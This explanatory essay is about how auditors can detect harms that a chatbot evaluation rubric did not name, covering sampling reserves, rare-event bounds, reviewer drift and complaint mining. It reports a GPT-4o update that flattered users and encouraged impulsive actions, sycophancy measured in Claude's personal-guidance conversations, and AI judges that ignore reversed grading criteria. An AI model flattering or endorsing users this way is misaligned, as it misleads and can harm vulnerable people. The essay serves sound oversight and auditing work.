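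Expected information gain cannot give the auditor a reason to review this answer for its flattery, because the calculation covers only the labels in the rubric. If the model is certain that the label will be "harmless", the label has no entropy, and for any quantity $\psi$

$$I(\psi; y_i) \le H[y_i] = 0$$

If the kind of harm had not been defined when the outputs were sampled, nobody had named a target. This differs from the case where only the evidence is late, because there the auditor can at least name whatever the evidence eventually shows as the target and wait for it.

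Adding an "other harm" option to the rubric is a partial remedy. The auditor can then design the sample to estimate the rate of other harms, but has to guess how those harms are distributed across the strata. An auditor who has no idea which risk scores they will have would naturally assume that their labels vary equally in every stratum. The standard deviations then cancel out of Neyman's formula, leaving $n_h = nW_h$, which is proportional sampling. So an auditor who knows nothing about a future harm should look for it in a random sample. The option also works only if the reviewers notice that something is wrong.

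### Two harms that entered the tests late

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

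OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but there was no label for it that a reviewer or a test could assign. This gap is probably common, since, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A rubric can omit a common harm. In a 2026 passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. These figures concern a different company's model, but at a rate of 9%, a random sample of a thousand such conversations would contain about 90 sycophantic ones, and reviewers without a label for sycophancy could read them all without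 recording any.

OpenAI took longer to add emotional reliance on chatbots to its tests. In May 2025 it had researchers working on the problem, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In October the company added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, along with mental-health emergencies other than suicide. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the results of the new tests on the August 15 version of the company's default model, which it had launched before the tests existed. The table shows the share of responses that an AI grader found acceptable.

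| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The results show that a company can judge an old model by a new standard, but not how often the August model failed its users. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which also makes the old version look worse in the comparison. Finding the August rate would require a random sample of conversations from August.

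OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions will change. An auditor who still has the old sample can avoid this problem by having experts label both old and new conversations under the same definition.

### Reviewers' standards change as they read

Definitions also change during a review. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes an experiment in which nine people who build software with language models graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets, and wrote criteria for good outputs. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two people, for example, at first failed any output that contained a name that was not a proper noun, but later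 wanted to accept outputs in which most of the names were proper nouns. The paper calls these changes "criteria drift".

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An auditor who checks only for consistency would miss this.

This was a small study of engineers who had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool. Experts with a settled rubric may drift less, but *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found drift and disagreement when people evaluated language models' answers over three rounds.

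How often reviewers see harm may also affect what they count as harm. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average shift is probably an overestimate.

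When people sort items into categories without feedback, the category can widen instead as clear cases become rare. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found this for judgements of what counts as mental illness, though the effects were small. Pharmacists reviewing logs seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so what they count as harmful might widen as the chatbot improves, which would hide some of the improvement. Few of these experiments involved reading text, so it is hard to predict which way the standard will shift in any particular audit.

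This matters for uneven sampling. In the three-stratum example, half of the middle-score answers are harmful but only one in a thousand of the low-score answers are, so pharmacists who read one stratum at a time might apply a different standard in each. Weighting would not correct the difference. The auditor can reduce this risk by mixing the strata in random order. Putting some previously labelled answers back into the queue would show whether the standard has changed.

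*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which version of the written policy each label followed and publishes each set of expert-labelled examples as a numbered version. To choose new examples, the system uses each candidate's image to estimate how likely it is to belong to the existing set, and favours those with a low probability. Experts therefore see unfamiliar material, some of it from user reports. This is a good way to find gaps in a rubric, but the resulting set deliberately differs from ordinary traffic, so its share of violations is not an estimate of the overall rate.

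### Reserving part of the budget for random draws

A *uniform reserve* is a fixed share of the review budget that the auditor spends on outputs drawn purely at random. Its main advantage is a guarantee about harms that nobody has defined yet. As in the sampling mixture described earlier, a uniform share $\varepsilon$ keeps every weight, $1/(Nq_i)$, at or below $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose that a year later someone defines a new harm, and let $h_i = 1$ if output $i$ shows it. Experts reread the stored sample under the new definition, and the auditor estimates the rate $R_h$ with the original weights. If the $n$ draws are independent, each with probabilities $q_i$, the variance is

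$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}_h) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{h_i}{N^2 q_i} - R_h^2\right) \le \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{R_h}{\varepsilon} - R_h^2\right)$$

A simple random sample of the same size would have a variance of $R_h(1-R_h)/n$. The ratio of the bound to this is

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon - R_h}{1 - R_h}$$

which is close to $1/\varepsilon$ when the new harm is rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the variance is at most about five times that of a simple random sample, and the standard error at most about 2.2 times. The new harm may lie entirely among outputs that the old classifier scored as safe, and the bound still holds.

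The bound describes the worst case, since the auditor could get almost the same precision from the 200 uniform draws alone. The actual variance is often much lower. Suppose the auditor of the medicines chatbot mixes a 20% reserve with sampling probabilities that match Neyman allocation. The low stratum then gets about 893 reviews instead of 869, and each low-score answer has a weight of 1.11. For a rare new harm confined to that stratum, the variance would be only 11% higher than with simple random sampling. The reserve hardly affects the original estimate, raising the standard error of $R$ from 0.1139 to 0.1142 percentage points.

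A reserve causes a larger drop in the number of harmful answers found when an audit concentrates on a few outputs. With a reserve, an operator who would otherwise review only high-score answers would find about 760 harmful answers instead of 950. The reserve is also more useful in such an audit, as the next table shows. If one low-score answer in a thousand has the new harm, the chance that $n$ low-score reviews include at least one such answer is $1 - 0.999^n$.

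| Plan for 1,000 reviews | Low-score reviews | Chance of including the new harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0 | 0% |
| Uncertainty sampling with a 20% reserve | 198 | 18% |
| Neyman, strong prior that low scores are safe | 219 | 20% |
| The same with a 20% reserve | 373 | 31% |
| Neyman, no earlier audit | 869 | 58% |
| Uniform | 990 | 63% |

Uncertainty sampling without a reserve could not include any cases of the harm if it took only outputs with middle scores, however large the budget. The other plans may include only one or two cases, enough to show that the harm exists but only to estimate its rate very roughly.

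### Relabelling the old sample

For this to work, the auditor has to store each sampled output, its sampling probability, the size of the pool, and the version of the model and rubric. The auditor should also store the earlier conversation, because a reply that looks supportive by itself may be the tenth in a row to endorse a delusion. If the company keeps its whole log, the auditor can instead draw a new sample aimed at the newly defined harm. The stored sample is essential when the company has deleted the rest of the log.

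Having experts reread a thousand answers is expensive, so an auditor may want an AI judge to apply the new rubric, but the judge may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions for testing AI models, and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion while leaving the conversation and response unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in 16.8% of cases in tests with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, and stronger judges may do better. Still, a judge that ignores the rubric would reproduce the old labels, and the auditor might conclude that the new harm was absent. Experts should therefore relabel at least a random part of the sample, and the auditor can also use their labels to correct the judge's average.

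One message may not reveal emotional reliance, so the auditor may need to sample users and read several conversations from each. A sample of messages also over-represents heavy users, since someone who sends a hundred messages is about a hundred times as likely to appear as someone who sends one.

Privacy limits how long anyone should keep sampled conversations. In one Reddit post, a person who had used a chatbot as a therapist was terrified that the conversations would leak, even after deleting them and closing the account. If companies honour deletions, as they should, the stored sample will gradually lose the conversations that users most regret, and these may be more harmful than average. Storing short summaries instead would reduce the privacy risk, but a summary written under the old rubric may omit what the new one requires.

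### What an empty sample shows

If experts reread the sample and find no case of the new harm, the true rate may still be above zero. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit. With a true rate $r$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ independent random draws is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no cases among 1,000 random answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 cases in the pool. With only the 200 draws from a uniform reserve, the limit is 1.5%.

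*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test models before release. A model that gives a harmful response to one request in a thousand has a 73.1% chance of giving none in a set of 313 requests. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 requests, but the largest of the eight sets examined had 2,100.

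The limit assumes that reviewers would recognise every case they read. If they recognise only a share $c$ of cases, the limit rises to $3/(nc)$. With $c = 20\%$ and 1,000 draws, it is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The limit in *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting stored records that match a description, similarly requires every matching record to pass the search threshold.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

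The rule of three applies to one harm that someone has already named. A hundred unnamed kinds of harm, each affecting 0.03% of answers, would together affect 3%. The *Good–Turing estimate* addresses the total. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ random draws, the estimated chance that the next draw belongs to a kind not yet seen is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, let $p_k$ be the share of outputs that belong to kind $k$. The chance of missing that kind in all $n$ draws is $(1-p_k)^n$, and the chance of seeing it exactly once is $np_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all kinds gives

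$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

where $M$ is the true share of outputs that belong to unseen kinds. The two sums are almost equal, since they differ by at most $1/n$.

Suppose the pharmacists find six harmful answers among 1,000 random ones: three wrong doses and one each of three other kinds. Harmless answers count as a single kind that they have already seen. The estimate is $3/1{,}000 = 0.3\%$, so about 3,000 answers in the pool may show kinds of harm that the pharmacists have not seen. The number of kinds seen once could easily have been one or five by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from 1,000 draws is within 16 percentage points of the truth, which is far too loose to help here.

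The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of harm. If the auditor decided that two of the three single cases were both bad advice about timing, only one kind would have appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 0.1%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, posture and intensity raised the share of the data that fell in categories with few examples. The method assumes independent draws, which is doubtful for the sensor data because neighbouring time windows overlapped. Because of this assumption, an auditor should count kinds only among the uniform draws, and a software update could make the estimate obsolete.

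Software testers avoid relying on anyone to recognise a fault. *STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to tools that feed a program millions of generated inputs and record which path each input takes through the code. In one example, the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. The chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new flaw, if every new flaw lies on a new path. An auditor could count topics of conversation in the same way, without any expert verdicts. But this method would miss sycophancy, because it appears in conversations about familiar topics.

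### Seeing what nobody asked about

Medical studies give some idea of how often experts notice a problem outside their task. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, one of which contained a sentence that did not belong. For about half of the physicians, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75.0% of them noticed it. For the others, it was a normal eye-examination result in the middle of a description of bones, and only 21.7% noticed it. Senior doctors did somewhat better than trainees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

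Some physicians may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it, and the misplaced eye result posed no danger. Still, an unfamiliar harm in a fluent chatbot answer is probably more like the eye result than the television quotation. If pharmacists noticed 21.7% of cases of the new harm, there would be a 58% chance that a Neyman sample included a case, but only a 17% chance that a pharmacist noticed one.

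Instructions strongly affect what reviewers notice. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists asked to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. This is the best argument for rereading old outputs under a new rubric instead of searching the reviewers' old notes. Hults and colleagues caution that many studies do not establish why people missed something, but they suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. An auditor could do this cheaply by giving part of the uniform reserve to someone without the rubric and asking what, if anything, seems wrong with each answer.

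### Learning of new harms from the public

Users may notice a new harm before reviewers do. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other early signs after the GPT-4o update, and the problem was clear within two days of the full release.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tested a way to collect such complaints by using an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model found about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or fear of it. It extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones, and sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an existing list of harms.

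They then compared the result with an expert list of 24 risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. The categories also included harms missing from the expert list, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described this grief. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good.

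Even a random sample of outputs would not have reliably revealed this grief, because people were harmed by losing the model, not by anything it wrote. Public posts can also describe harm to people who never used the system, such as patients whose doctors entered their details into a chatbot.

Posts showing the effects of such changes appeared within days, as Rowe and colleagues say. But the researchers built the categories afterwards from all 18 months of data, so the study does not show that the method would have identified a new harm within days. The method also favours common complaints. The model built the final list from the 20,000 most frequent of 43,000 descriptions, and some topics in the posts were too rare to get a category.

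The study's accuracy check shows why sampling probabilities matter. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the AI model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. They agreed with 35 of the selections and found one harm among the rejected posts, which gives the reported recall of 97% (35 of 36). But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of all rejected posts described a harm, the model would have missed roughly 100,000 such posts and correctly selected about 400,000, so its recall over the whole collection would be nearer 80%. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post.

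Posts can supply the definition that the rubric lacked, but they cannot show how common a harm is. Nobody knows how many affected people stayed silent, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. If complaints about flattery led an auditor to add it to the rubric, pharmacists could reread the 200 answers that were sampled uniformly and set aside last year. Finding four cases of flattery would suggest a rate of about 2% for that year.
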